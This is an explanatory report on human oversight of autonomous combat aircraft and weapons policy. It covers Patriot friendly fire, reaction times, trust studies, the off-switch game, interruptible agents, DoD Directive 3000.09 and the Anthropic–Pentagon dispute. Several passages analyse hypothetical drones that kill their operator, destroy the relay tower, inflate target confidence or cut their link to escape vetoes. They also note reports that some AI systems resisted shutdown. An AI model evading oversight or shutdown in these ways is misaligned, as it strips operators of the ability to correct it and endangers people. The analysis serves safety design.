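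The war also made false alarms more of a problem, because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, during which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the computer mistook one sortie in 5,000 for a missile, it would classify 99.98 per cent of friendly flights correctly but still raise about eight false alarms alongside the nine real ones. A crew that trusted every alarm would be wrong almost half the time. In practice, US Patriot units hit friendly aircraft in two of their 11 engagements.

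A separate problem is that people who seldom do a task by hand get worse at it, and then struggle when they have to step in. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied". Hawley adds that the Army had cut training and used less experienced crews since 1991, so some operators may never have had these skills.

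People also find it very hard to stay alert when almost nothing happens. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the shootdowns, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

### How much time air combat allows

A dogfight can leave a supervisor far less than a minute to step in. The X-62A's nose-to-nose passes had a closing speed of about 1,200 miles per hour. Jets 2,000 feet apart would meet in 1.1 seconds at that speed.

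The aircraft itself needs part of that time to get out of the way. A jet that accelerates sideways at a takes

√(2s / a)

seconds to move a distance s. Moving 50 feet, about the length of an F-16, at five times the acceleration of gravity takes about 0.8 seconds. This leaves about a third of a second for the pilot to notice the danger, decide what to do and move the stick. A person who is waiting for a single signal and has one button to press takes about a quarter of a second. Recognising an unexpected danger and choosing a response takes longer. The jet also has to roll and build up the turn, which the formula ignores.

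A satellite link makes this worse because a geostationary satellite is about 35,800 kilometres up. A signal takes at least 0.24 seconds to travel from the aircraft to the operator, and the operator's command takes as long to get back. The table subtracts the 0.8 seconds for the manoeuvre and, in the last column, also the link's 0.48-second round-trip delay.

| Distance between the jets | Time until they meet | Left for a pilot on board | Left for an operator on a satellite link |
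|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 feet | 1.1 seconds | 0.3 seconds | None |
| 1 nautical mile | 3.5 seconds | 2.7 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
| 5 nautical miles | 17.3 seconds | 16.5 seconds | 16.0 seconds |
| 10 nautical miles | 34.5 seconds | 33.7 seconds | 33.3 seconds |

Processing the signals also takes time on a real link. A satellite in low orbit would cut the travel time to a few hundredths of a second, but the operator would still be too slow at 2,000 feet. A person can't reliably break off at the merge, so the agent or an automatic monitor has to prevent a collision there.

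A supervisor also has too little time to approve each gun shot, because a chance to fire head-on lasts less than two seconds. The supervisor would have to approve use of the gun for a whole fight or a set period.

A human supervisor can still decide whether the aircraft enters the fight. At ten nautical miles, they have about half a minute to call it back, although turning away may expose its tail to an enemy missile. They can also allow or refuse a long-range missile shot. The drone in the earlier example launched 33 seconds after consent, so an operator with a working link had time to change their mind. Before take-off, planners may have hours to set the area where the aircraft is allowed to fight.

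### Watching an agent fight

All of these times apply only if the supervisor is paying attention, which is less likely when the pilot has other work to do, as DARPA intends. In the University of Iowa's flights with an L-29 trainer, which measured pilots' trust, the AI produced control inputs and a safety pilot carried them out, according to *Automating Flight Control*.

In a study from the same university, *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) had nine pilots each manage a mission while watching an agent fly their aircraft in a dogfight. Across nine live-flight scenarios, they recorded the pilots' eye movements, mental workload and performance on the mission task, as well as how often the pilots checked on the agent and when they disengaged it.

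The team concluded that it could measure signs of trust during a flight, but not yet whether a pilot trusted the agent too much, too little or about the right amount. An eye tracker can show that a pilot rarely checks on the agent. Without some measure of how well the agent is flying, it can't show whether the pilot is making good use of their time or repeating the Patriot crews' mistake by leaving a bad agent unchecked.

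Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system that helps pilots divide their attention between the AI agent and other tasks. DARPA's programme partly paid for the work. Pilots flew live combat manoeuvres in which an agent appeared to control the aircraft. With the system, they did better at their other tasks, had a lower mental workload and trusted the agent more. These results are encouraging, but more trust is only an improvement if the agent is reliable. The results also don't measure how quickly a pilot can take over.

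Better automation can also make a supervisor less aware of what is happening. *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* (2024) describes a simulator experiment in which non-pilots flew a surveillance mission with one of two autopilots. The simpler one needed a person to steer it around enemy ships, while the other avoided them by itself. With the simpler autopilot, 70.3 per cent of participants passed a question about the situation, against 44.4 per cent with the more capable one. But the more capable autopilot led to less damage to the aircraft. Such an autopilot may therefore make most flights safer while leaving the team less prepared to respond when it fails.

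### Supervising four aircraft

A person directing several aircraft has to judge whether the data from each one is reliable. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, put 28 people, half of them military pilots, in an F-16 simulator. Participants used a tablet in the cockpit to direct four simulated drones against enemy air defences. In each mission they had to sort five radar sources into real targets and decoys. The tablet combined the drones' sensor data into a confidence score, and under the rules, participants were to treat a score above 80 per cent as a recommendation to attack. They could also look at each drone's own data.

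Each participant flew four missions. The scores were right throughout one mission and unreliable throughout another. In the third, the first three scores were right and the last two were unreliable, and the fourth reversed this order. Participants identified targets less accurately when the scores were unreliable throughout the mission or at its start. They also followed the recommendations less often in those two missions, so they did notice some of the errors.

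Trust depended heavily on how a mission began. On a scale from 1 to 5, it averaged 3.82 in the two missions that started well and 2.37 in the two that started badly. When the scores turned bad partway through a mission, trust did not fall significantly, even though participants learned after each decision whether they had been right, which a pilot in combat might not find out for hours.

The extra work of avoiding hostile boats had less effect than the researchers expected. Participants who reported a higher workload did worse in only one of the four missions, perhaps because avoiding the boats was not demanding enough. In an earlier experiment on drones for search and rescue, Hartzler found significantly worse results under a higher workload. Both studies came from CAE, a company that sells military training.

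Experienced pilots may be better at judging each drone separately. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes a simulation in which fighter pilots monitored four drones for errors and picked one for a strike. An unreliable drone did not significantly lower their trust in the others. This is useful if the drones fail independently, but if all four run the same software, a fault in one is a good reason to doubt the rest.

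### Restoring control

The Defense Science Board thought the Army could fix much of the Patriot problem by giving operators more control, better displays and better training. The Army's later record offers limited support for this. In 2006 the Army tested new software and a fire coordination centre, so that each decision to fire drew on more people and information. Hawley reports that friendly-fire errors like those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. But the crews had not trained properly, so the result is weak evidence against the new centre.

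By 2017, trainees were learning to question the computer's classifications, but their courses were not much longer, and Hawley writes that similar mistakes still occurred when tests departed from the script. He calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects. But a large missile attack would overwhelm people who had to approve every shot, and he thinks expert crews who know when to distrust the software can use it prudently.

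He points to air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks as places where people do dangerous work reliably for years. Patriot operators, by contrast, often moved on before they became fully proficient. Fighter pilots who direct drones should have an advantage because they spend years learning air combat. They could lose some of that skill if agents do most of the flying, so they will still need to practise fighting by hand. They also need to practise with drones that make mistakes. Search, who has flight-tested such drones, writes in *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026) that his greatest challenge was the moment when one keystroke changed his job from flying to something quite different.

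Displays help most when they show evidence that the software has not already used. The RAF inquiry thought that the crew that fired on the Tornado would have been more likely to recognise it as friendly if they had seen the wider traffic picture. Similarly, an infrared image could help a drone pilot check the identity of a target that the software had identified only by radar.

Moving the decision earlier gives people more time, but it can prevent the system from doing its job. After the F/A-18's loss, the US Air Force let Patriot batteries fire only with its specific permission, even in self-defence. The batteries did not fire again during the campaign, so they hit no more friendly aircraft. But a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission, and Hawley thinks it was lucky that no more missiles came. Planners who choose a drone's combat area before take-off have hours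 to study the airline routes through it, but they cannot know which aircraft will be there when the drone arrives.

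## The story of the drone that attacked its operator

The Patriot crews could have stopped their weapons, but they trusted the software too much or misunderstood what it would do. In June 2023, news outlets around the world carried a story about the opposite problem, a drone that killed its operator to avoid being stopped. Nobody had run the test described in the story, but the reasoning behind it is partly sound.

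### What Hamilton said

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference held in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. Robinson and Bridgewater write in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* that he had helped develop Auto GCAS, the system that pulls F-16s up before they hit the ground. He said pilots had resisted it because it took control from them.

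Hamilton described training a drone in simulation to destroy surface-to-air missile sites. The drone earned points for each site, but a human operator sometimes refused permission to attack. "It killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective," he said, as quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"*. When the trainers deducted points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

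The Society's conference report called this a "simulated test", and the press began reporting it about a week later. Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* was one of the early articles. On 2 June the Society added a correction. Hamilton had told it that he "mis-spoke", that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never tested an armed AI in this way, even in simulation. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such test had happened.

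She added that his comments had apparently been "taken out of context". That was unfair to the reporters, because Hamilton himself had said, "We were training it in simulation". The War Zone questioned whether Air Force headquarters would know about an obscure test at Eglin Air Force Base. But Hamilton, who commanded a test group there, also says the test never took place. The story is therefore not evidence of how any real agent has behaved.

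Hamilton still called the outcome "plausible". Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone* (2023) that he did not think it could have happened as described. Both may be right, because the drone's scoring rewards getting rid of the operator, but an agent can act on that only if several other conditions are met.

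### Points for targets

Suppose a drone finds ten missile sites, earns one point for each one it destroys, and has an operator who vetoes 30 per cent of its attacks. (Hamilton gave no figure.) It scores 7 if it obeys the vetoes and 10 if nobody can veto its attacks. A five-point penalty for killing the operator reduces the score for that tactic to 5, so training would steer the drone away from it. Destroying the communications tower still scores 10. If the trainers penalise that too, the drone can fly out of radio range. A penalty for attacking vetoed sites would not help either, because the operator could not veto any sites without contact with the drone.

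This calculation assumes that the drone may attack unless someone stops it, so the human is on the loop. In Hamilton's story, however, the operator gave the final go-ahead. If the drone has to wait for approval, killing the operator ends the approvals it needs to earn points. A working consent lock would also have stopped it from firing at the operator. The story would require the software to rewrite its own rules, and The War Zone asked whether it could.

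Making the drone wait for approval leaves a less obvious problem. The drone can still earn more points by getting more attacks approved, for example by reporting doubtful targets with too much confidence. If this raises the number of approved attacks from seven to nine, the drone gains two points, and a lock on the weapons does not prevent this.

The agent also has to discover the tactic by trial and error. It can do so only if the simulator includes an operator or a tower that the drone can destroy, and if the vetoes stop once either is destroyed. The simulator in DARPA's 2020 contest had two aircraft and a minimum altitude but no operator, so an agent trained there could not have learned to attack one.

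If a simulator did include an operator, an agent could attack it without understanding what an operator is. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, told DefenseScoop that surprising behaviour in these agents rarely comes from a higher-level understanding that turns them against their controllers. More often, they follow their instructions literally or exploit a flaw in the scoring. He gave the example of a program that learned to avoid losing at Tetris by pausing the game just before it lost.

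The War Zone asked why the trainers in the story penalised attacks on friendly forces instead of blocking them. A block is stronger than a penalty because no number of points can outweigh it, but it covers only the attacks that engineers have thought of. Trainers could also give the drone the same point for a vetoed site as for a destroyed one. The drone would then score 10 with or without the operator, so it would gain nothing by removing the veto. It would also gain nothing by protecting the veto, and if the award were too high, it would gain by provoking vetoes.

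### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions in which a machine does better by keeping its off switch working. The machine in their game tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off. The payoff is 0 whenever the machine is switched off.

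Suppose the machine thinks an attack has an 80 per cent chance of being worth +10, because the target is an enemy missile site, and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20, because it is a friendly one. Acting immediately is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

on average. A well-informed person would allow the good attack and stop the bad one, so deferring is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The machine gains 4 by deferring, which is the expected harm that the person prevents. If the attack looked bad on average, the machine's best choice without the person would be to switch itself off, and the gain from deferring would be the expected benefit of the good attacks that the person allows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the gain from deferring to a perfectly rational person is never negative, and is positive whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad.

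The proof depends on the person's answer containing information about whether the attack is good. If vetoes were random and stopped 30 per cent of attacks, deferring would be worth only 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, so the machine would do better to act. The drone in Hamilton's story is in a similar position because its scoring treats every missile site as worth destroying, so a veto can only lower its score.

People also make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the attack is good or bad, deferring is worth

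8(1 − e) − 4e = 8 − 12e

This value falls to 4, the same as the value of acting immediately, when the person is wrong a third of the time. The more certain the machine is, the fewer mistakes by the person it takes to make the two values equal.

| Machine's confidence that the attack is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a person who is never wrong | Value of deferring to a person who is wrong 10% of the time | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
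|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 0% |

These figures depend on the machine's confidence, whether or not it is justified. A machine that is wrongly certain gains by ignoring the person when it most needs correcting. A person who approves everything, as a crew with automation bias might, also gives the machine no reason to defer, because deferring is then worth 4, the same as acting.

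Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a milder model of human error, in which people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. They agree that some people should not have the off switch, such as a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the machine may have.

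Engineers can't solve the problem just by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then be too unsure to choose useful actions. The game also leaves out losses from delay, which can be large in air combat. If half the targets escape while the machine waits for an answer, deferring is worth 4 instead of 8, and the gain disappears. In the game, the person's decision is also the machine's only source of information. A machine with other sources might do better to disable the switch, gather more information and decide for itself.

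### Learning from interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied agents that keep learning while people interrupt them. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is outside in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it in. A trip outside is then worth only about 0.5 on average, so the shutdowns may teach the robot to stay indoors, even though the person only wanted to keep it dry.

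Orseau and Armstrong's remedy starts by treating an interruption as an action forced on the agent, not as something that happens in its surroundings. The effect then depends on the learning method. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that both estimate how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate towards

r + γ × (value of the best next action)

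and Sarsa moves its estimate towards

r + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

where r is the reward just received and γ is the discount factor. When someone stops the robot outside, Q-learning still uses the value of carrying the box, because that was the best action available. Sarsa uses the value of stopping, so it learns that going outside pays badly. Orseau and Armstrong prove that interruptions do not change what Q-learning eventually learns, and that Sarsa has the same property if its update uses the action the agent would have chosen for itself.

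The proof has conditions that a real jet can't meet. The agent must be able to try every action in every situation repeatedly, so it can never crash. Interruptions must also sometimes fail at first, or the agent might never learn what happens when nobody stops it. On one schedule that satisfies the proof, with its constant set to 1, after a million steps (more than five hours of flying at fifty steps a second) the agent would still follow its own choice on about 7 per cent of steps while someone held the button down. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but a real jet's disengage switch has to work every time.

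The proof also doesn't cover the methods behind the best-known combat agents. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods can easily be made safe to interrupt. These methods adjust the agent's behaviour directly, and they include proximal policy optimisation, which Heron used to train Falco and which learns from the actions the agent actually took. Soft actor-critic, which Lockheed Martin used, is closer to the corrected version of Sarsa, because its critic estimates the value of a next action drawn from the agent's own policy. But it uses neural networks, while the proof assumes a separate estimate for every action in every situation.

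### What a combat agent can learn, perceive and reach

An agent that does not learn during a flight cannot discover during that flight that avoiding the switch earns more reward. The rules of the 2020 contest barred agents from learning during the event, and the X-62A's engineers reprogrammed their agents between flights. A takeover would therefore affect such an agent only if engineers later used the flight's data for training. Leaving interrupted flights out of the training data can also bias what the agent learns, as Orseau and Armstrong warn. If pilots take over whenever a low pull-up looks likely to fail, the remaining data will contain only successful low pull-ups, and the agent will overrate the maneuver.

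Lockheed Martin's 2020 agent also had no way to detect a switch. Its inputs described only the two aircraft, and its outputs controlled only its own aircraft. On the X-62A, the disengage switch works without any input from the agent. An agent on board could still keep the pilot from using the switch by turning hard enough to make the pilot black out, which is a good reason to enforce g-limits outside the agent.

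In recent experiments, some general-purpose AI systems have resisted being shut down, so the concern no longer rests on thought experiments alone.

The software on an armed drone has more ways to avoid control than a dogfighting agent does. The drone has to detect when its radio link fails so that it can follow its lost-link plan. Software that chooses the route can also break the link by flying too low or by turning so that a wing blocks the antenna. If losing the link cancels or suspends the operator's consent to an attack, the drone scores more by staying in contact. But if the drone may continue with an attack once it is approved, breaking the link prevents the operator from calling off the attack.

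An agent trained under the continue rule, with points only for destroyed targets, could therefore learn to drop out of contact soon after receiving consent, even without any concept of an operator. Engineers could look for this in simulation by comparing how often the drone loses its link just after consent and at other times.

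## What United States policy requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not ban them or require a person to approve every shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made both points about the original version, and the 2023 revision changed neither. The Air Force has promised that a human operator will decide on every weapon release from its new drones. This goes further than the directive, so the service could drop the promise and still comply.

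### Which version applies

Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, issued DoD Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The latest public version (Department of Defense, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2023) took effect on 25 January 2023. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026).

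The deadline for a new version of the directive was 3 September, but none appears to have been published by early December. The Pentagon may have changed the directive quietly, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2023 text is the best available guide, though it may no longer be in force.

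### Who selects the target

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track targets, suggest them to the operator, choose when to fire and guide the missile.

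This classification depends on who selects the targets, regardless of how the aircraft flies. If a pilot picks one enemy fighter and lets an AI agent fight it, the jet is a semi-autonomous weapon, even if the agent does all the flying and decides when to fire. If a second enemy joins the fight and the agent can decide to shoot at it too, the jet is an autonomous weapon.

The phrase "specific target groups" is harder to apply. Four bombers in formation are clearly a specific group, but "every fighter that enters this area in the next hour" probably is not, because the operator cannot know which aircraft will come. The directive sets no maximum size for a group. It also does not say how carefully the operator must choose, so a pilot who has eight seconds to decide and accepts whatever the software suggests has still formally selected the target.

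Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions because people routinely confuse the existing terms. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes treating the whole chain of software from detection to strike as a weapon system. This would matter if one program identified an aircraft, another ranked it as a threat and a third proposed the shot. Each program would only assist the operator, but together they might leave the operator very little to decide.

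### Judgment, limits and tests

Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States has deliberately kept the word "appropriate" flexible. In a 2018 paper for talks at the United Nations, it said that the right level can differ between weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon, and that judgment does not require manual control. A commander might exercise judgment by choosing where, when and against what to send a drone. This flexibility lets one rule cover both a missile battery and a fighter, but it makes it hard to show that any particular design breaks the rule.

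The clause on time and place is easier to test. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. A drone that has lost its link can't receive that input, so it must end the engagement.

Time limits can be tighter than they look. In the earlier example, an operator consented to a shot at 70 kilometres, the drone launched 33 seconds later, and the missile flew for another 38. If the operator's approval lasted 60 seconds and the engagement ended only when the missile arrived, that shot would be 11 seconds late. Launching 11 seconds sooner would not fix this, because the missile would have further to fly. If t is the number of seconds between consent and launch, the total time in seconds is

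t + (70,000 − 600t) / 1,300

where 600 metres per second is the speed at which the two aircraft close and 1,300 is the speed at which the missile and target do. The total is 60 when t is about 11. The drone would therefore have to fire from about 63 kilometres instead of 50, which gives the target a better chance of escaping. A commander who wants good shots has to allow more time, and more can change in the target area while the missile is on its way.

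Testing has to give enough confidence that the weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. The public tests of the Air Force's drones are still far from this, since the target of the July 2026 missile shot existed only in software. Developers also have to retest the software after changing it, to check that its safety features still work. Engineers could reprogram an armed drone in service almost daily, as they did the X-62A's agents, only if they could retest it just as fast.

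The directive also requires the operator's display to be easy for trained people to understand, to show the system's status, and to come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Before the F/A-18 was lost in 2003, such a display might have reminded the Patriot director that his batteries were in automatic mode.

### Senior review, exemptions and the waiver

Unless they are exempt, autonomous weapons need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials check the design against the requirements on judgment, limits and testing, and lawyers review it at both stages.

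The directive exempts four groups of weapons:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, provided that those on uncrewed aircraft cannot select new targets when communications fail
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend a base with people on site, or a vehicle with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only materiel, meaning equipment such as missiles
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles on operations against materiel targets
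- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel

The exemption for defending bases covers weapons such as a Patriot battery in automatic mode. It is based on the assumption that a supervisor can stop a bad shot in time, and the loss of the F/A-18 is evidence that this is not always true.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The legal review is still required, but the deputy secretary judges what is urgent.

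### Three designs for a wingman

The table applies these rules to a drone that waits for consent, one that may fire within an approved area, and one that may fire after losing its link. The last two each have two versions, because the requirements depend on what the drone may shoot at.

| What the drone may do | Class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Fire only at a target that an operator has selected, with a working link | Semi-autonomous | No |
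| Choose any enemy aircraft in an approved area, with an operator watching | Autonomous | Yes |
| Shoot down missiles aimed at itself in an approved area, with an operator watching | Autonomous | Probably not |
| After losing its link, fire at a target that an operator selected earlier | Semi-autonomous | No |
| After losing its link, select a new target | Autonomous | Yes |

The drone that waits for consent is exempt from the review only if it has no autonomous mode. If it had one for emergencies, it would need the review, even if the Air Force never expected to use that mode.

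Under the rules for defence, a supervised drone would probably require more approval to shoot down a missile aimed at the crewed F-22 beside it than to shoot down one aimed at itself. Defending itself is probably exempt, but the exemption for crewed aircraft covers only weapons on board the aircraft they defend.

The drone that fires after losing its link may also not need senior review. Under the continue rule described earlier, the operator chose the target before the link failed, so the drone is semi-autonomous, even though nobody can call off the attack. It must still meet the general requirements on judgment, limits and testing. If it mistakes another aircraft for its target and fires, that is an unintended engagement, which the design and tests are supposed to make unlikely.

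### How much the directive restrains

Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) thought the revision made the policy more usable. It turned a vague review into a procedure with a flowchart and set up a working group to tell developers whether their weapon needs review. It added no major new limits on autonomous weapons. The first approval comes before formal development, when changing a design is cheap. A team that has to explain to three senior officials how its drone will behave if it loses its communications link will probably think about the problem sooner.

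Outsiders cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped or changed a weapon. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular system with DefenseScoop. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and to limit its use of waivers. It also pointed out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones. It wants national law and a treaty instead of a department's internal policy.

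An October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, gives some idea of how well the Pentagon follows its own AI policies. It concerns a 2021 memo on responsible AI, which is separate from Directive 3000.09. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), auditors surveyed officials from ten of more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the memo, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and a memo is less binding than a directive. But the directive requires weapons that use AI to follow the department's responsible-AI policy, so the staff shortage affects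 the directive too.

The Pentagon's public assurances are stricter than its rules. An official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The April targeting doctrine anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that future wars may require fully autonomous systems. The directive allows for that change. It gives careful officials a workable procedure, but it only weakly restrains a secretary who doesn't want to be careful, because the secretary can rewrite it.

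### What Congress has required and proposed

Existing law mostly requires the Pentagon to report what it does. The Pentagon must notify Congress of changes to the directive, and the defence act for fiscal year 2025 requires yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Senator Ruben Gallego feared that the 2026 update would cut testing or weaken human judgment, and he wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what the Pentagon would do about the risks (Gallego, 2026).

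In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act that would write the directive's review process and its standard of human judgment into law. The Republican majority accepted text based largely on a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Autonomous weapons would need a way for operators to intervene or end an attack, fail-safes that allow manual control, and records of how they selected their targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures and near misses. The draft would ban using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, but it would not ban lethal autonomous weapons, and it urges the military to "maximize uses" of the technology.

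The requirement for a way to intervene could restrict a drone that attacks after losing its link, unless an approval that expires by itself would satisfy it. The Pentagon's testing office would have to examine such questions, although the administration had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The draft has no legal force unless both houses pass it and the president signs it.

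### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried to set a contractual limit that the directive does not contain. According to the company's court petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy and in September insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. An autonomous weapon can be lawful under US policy, so the Pentagon's wording would have allowed Claude's use in lethal autonomous warfare.

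In March 2026, after talks broke down, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. This barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic sued over both designations, arguing that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety.

The courts have split over the two designations. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's free speech rights and struck down one of them. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions through the model's training, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage".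 Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, welcomed the ruling because "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". Anthropic objects in its petition that the majority turned "a statute aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could apply to every government contractor.

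Michael's concern resembles the European fear of a hidden switch in the F-35. A supplier that can stop a weapon from working has some control over it, even if it has announced the limits in advance. Trump's June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that US forces depend on or prevent its use. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policy, though temporary exceptions are allowed. Removing a supplier's limits may make a weapon more dependable for its commander, but it leaves decisions about autonomous use to the Pentagon, under a directive that the Pentagon can change.

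Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably take the case because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

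## The dispute over meaningful human control

The Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Campaigners and many governments want a firmer standard, which they call meaningful human control. Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase into the debate in a 2013 paper on UK policy. British ministers had promised to keep weapons under human control, and the group wanted them to explain what that meant.

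Early papers by Article 36 compared two extremes. Almost nobody would accept a machine that used force with no human control. But a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, is hardly in control either. Article 36 left governments to work out how much more "meaningful human control" should require. Governments could therefore support the phrase while disagreeing about what it meant, and they still disagree.

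### Four kinds of control

Suppose an air force sends a drone to protect an area against enemy bombers. A person could approve each shot, or the drone could fire unless a person vetoes it. Both arrangements work only if that person has enough time and knows something the software doesn't. The Patriot crews in Iraq often lacked both the time and the extra information.

A third kind of control consists of limits that people set beforehand on the targets, the area and the duration. Nobody has to be watching when the drone fires. How much control this gives depends on how well planners can predict what will enter the area. If airliners cross it at random, at an average of λ per hour, the chance that at least one appears within T hours is

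1 − e^(−λT)

With two airliners an hour, the chance that one appears is about 4 per cent over 71 seconds, the time from consent to impact in the earlier example of a missile shot, and 98 per cent over a two-hour patrol. For the missile shot, the planner has approved an attack in a situation much like the one they looked at, but on the patrol the drone will almost certainly have to tell an airliner from a bomber by itself.

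The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a fourth kind of human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), with two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. The second, tracing, requires at least one of those people to understand what the system can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects.

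A system can meet these conditions without anyone pressing a button. Auto GCAS, which pulls F-16s up before they hit the ground, arguably meets both without the pilot's approval. The Patriot that shot down the Tornado arguably met neither, although its crew chose to fire. The system responded to the aircraft's flight path rather than to whether it was an enemy, and the Army's training had not prepared the crew for the computer's mistakes. The weakness of this approach is that an outsider can't easily check whether a system meets the conditions. An inspector can read a two-hour limit in a drone's settings, but would struggle to establish whether its software responds to a commander's reasons.

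### The text the experts agreed

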